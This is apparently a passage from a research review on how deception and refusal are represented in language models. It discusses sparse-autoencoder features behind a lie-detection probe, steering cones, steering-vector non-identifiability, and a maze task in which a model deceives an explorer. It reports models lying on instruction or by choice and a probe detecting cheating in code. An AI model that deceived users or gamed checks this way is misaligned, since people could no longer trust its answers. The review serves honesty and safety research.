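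The first row of the table does not fit neatly with the paper's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose its 16 features by how strongly each is active as well as how well it aligns with the probe. Of the groups of features, this one changed the probe's score most and flipped the most answers. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, only slightly more than these features did. The features that drive the probe's score therefore also drive the model's behaviour fairly well, but the probe's weights alone are not enough to identify which features drive either one, as the researchers acknowledge.

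It is less clear that the behaviour was deception. In one test, the model gave 800 answers before any intervention, of which 710 were "True" and 40.3% were correct. A model that consistently followed the instruction to lie would get almost everything wrong, but this one mostly answered "True" whether or not the statement was true. Removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. The researchers take this imbalance as a sign of causal control, but much of it is expected because there were about eight times as many "True" answers to change. Accuracy fell to 33.0%, so the intervention didn't make the model more honest.

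The method also depends on the autoencoder capturing the information the probe uses. When Tiwari and colleagues applied it to a probe that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing 50 features changed 32.7% of the probe's decisions on the reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% on the original activations.

Together, the 16 features account for most of the effect of one direction, which the dictionary splits into many pieces, so they shouldn't be counted as 16 dimensions of deception.

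### One mechanism behind many directions

Several orthogonal directions can steer a model through a single mechanism, because a small push affects the model's tendency to lie only through its component along $g$, the gradient of that tendency. For any $g$, there are five orthogonal directions that each have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with $g$. Every direction in their cone has a cosine similarity of at least that much with $g$, and the equal mixture of all five points along $g$. A small push along any of these directions would make the model lie more.

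A five-dimensional cone of this kind therefore exists around any single direction that affects the output. The same reasoning can extend to removal, which is how Yu and colleagues measured success. If all true statements have a similar score on $v$, removing $v$ is nearly the same as subtracting a fixed amount of it. The more dimensions a cone has, the smaller the share of $g$ each basis direction can have, which may help explain why larger cones worked worse in the small models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* also found that cones degrade faster with dimension in smaller models. It treats the independence of the basis directions as a separate question, which the existence of a cone does not settle.

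The two nearly orthogonal directions in Llama 3.1 70B are ambiguous in the same way. Even if they were exactly orthogonal, both could have a cosine of up to 0.71 with a shared $g$. In related work on refusal, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that steering with 11 distinct directions had much the same effect on how often models refused, but removing the direction for safety refusals left some other kinds of refusal partly intact.

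Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the general argument with the full output instead of one behaviour. If $J$ is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the model's output scores, and $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and no observation of the output can distinguish $v$ from $v + v_0$. This holds only for changes small enough that the later layers behave linearly.

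The experiments support the theory less strongly than the mathematical argument does. They cover truthfulness and four other traits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. For truthfulness, the cosine similarity between the difference-in-means vector and a PCA vector was 0.08 in Llama and −0.32 in Qwen. Replies steered with the two vectors differed by only about 0.1 standard deviations in how truthful a classifier judged them. That fits the theory, but two vectors would also give similar results if neither had much effect. Another test added random vectors of length one to the steering vector and again found little change. If the steering vector was much longer than one, this disturbance was too small to be informative.

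### Comparing one dimension with several

A direct test would measure whether adding dimensions improves control. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ran this test for refusal in two small models, using subspaces with 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensional if control improves up to $t$ dimensions and then levels off, and count an intervention as successful only if the reply stays coherent. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, but even five were not enough to control refusals that the prompt demanded regardless of the request. In the smaller model, removing three or more dimensions started to make replies incoherent.

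There appears to be no comparable study of deception as of October 2026, and one that used this definition would need a stronger baseline. Suppose that lying depends on a single direction $g$, but PCA spreads it over four components that contain 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its squared length. With steps of a fixed total length, the best possible effect is 63% of the maximum with one component, 84% with two, 95% with three and 100% with four. Control would improve up to four dimensions and then level off, even though $g$ alone would do as well as all four components. The right comparison is with the best single direction, which researchers could find by optimising for behaviour, as Yu and colleagues did.

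Cho and colleagues came closest to such a comparison, for correct and incorrect answers on TruthfulQA. They point out that neither steering nor removal limits how many dimensions a mechanism has, so they used distributed alignment search. This method learns a subspace in which swapping the activation components of a correct and an incorrect example flips the prediction. The best number of dimensions was one in GPT-2 Large, three in Llama 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2-7B, and five in the smallest GPT-2.

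One study concludes that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. A successful swap shows that a subspace is large enough to change the prediction, but a smaller one might be enough. In Qwen2-7B, performance fell only from 0.916 with three dimensions to 0.894 with 32, and such a small difference could easily come from fitting more parameters to limited data. Because the search optimises for an effect on the output, it could also find a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The examples are supplied answers rather than lies that the model produced on its own.

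For deception, it would be better to use scenarios where the model decides for itself whether to mislead. In *The Point of No Return* (2026), the model advises an explorer in a maze and can lead them away from the shortest path. The researchers find the sentence in the model's reasoning that commits it to deceiving, compute an honest-minus-deceptive direction for each of several attention heads, and add these directions while the model generates text. They then use labels from the environment to measure how often it deceives. Although each head has its own direction, all the heads write to the same residual stream, where their effects might share a single direction. To test this, one could add up what the heads write, steer with that single vector, and check whether it prevents as many deceptive replies as the separate head directions do.
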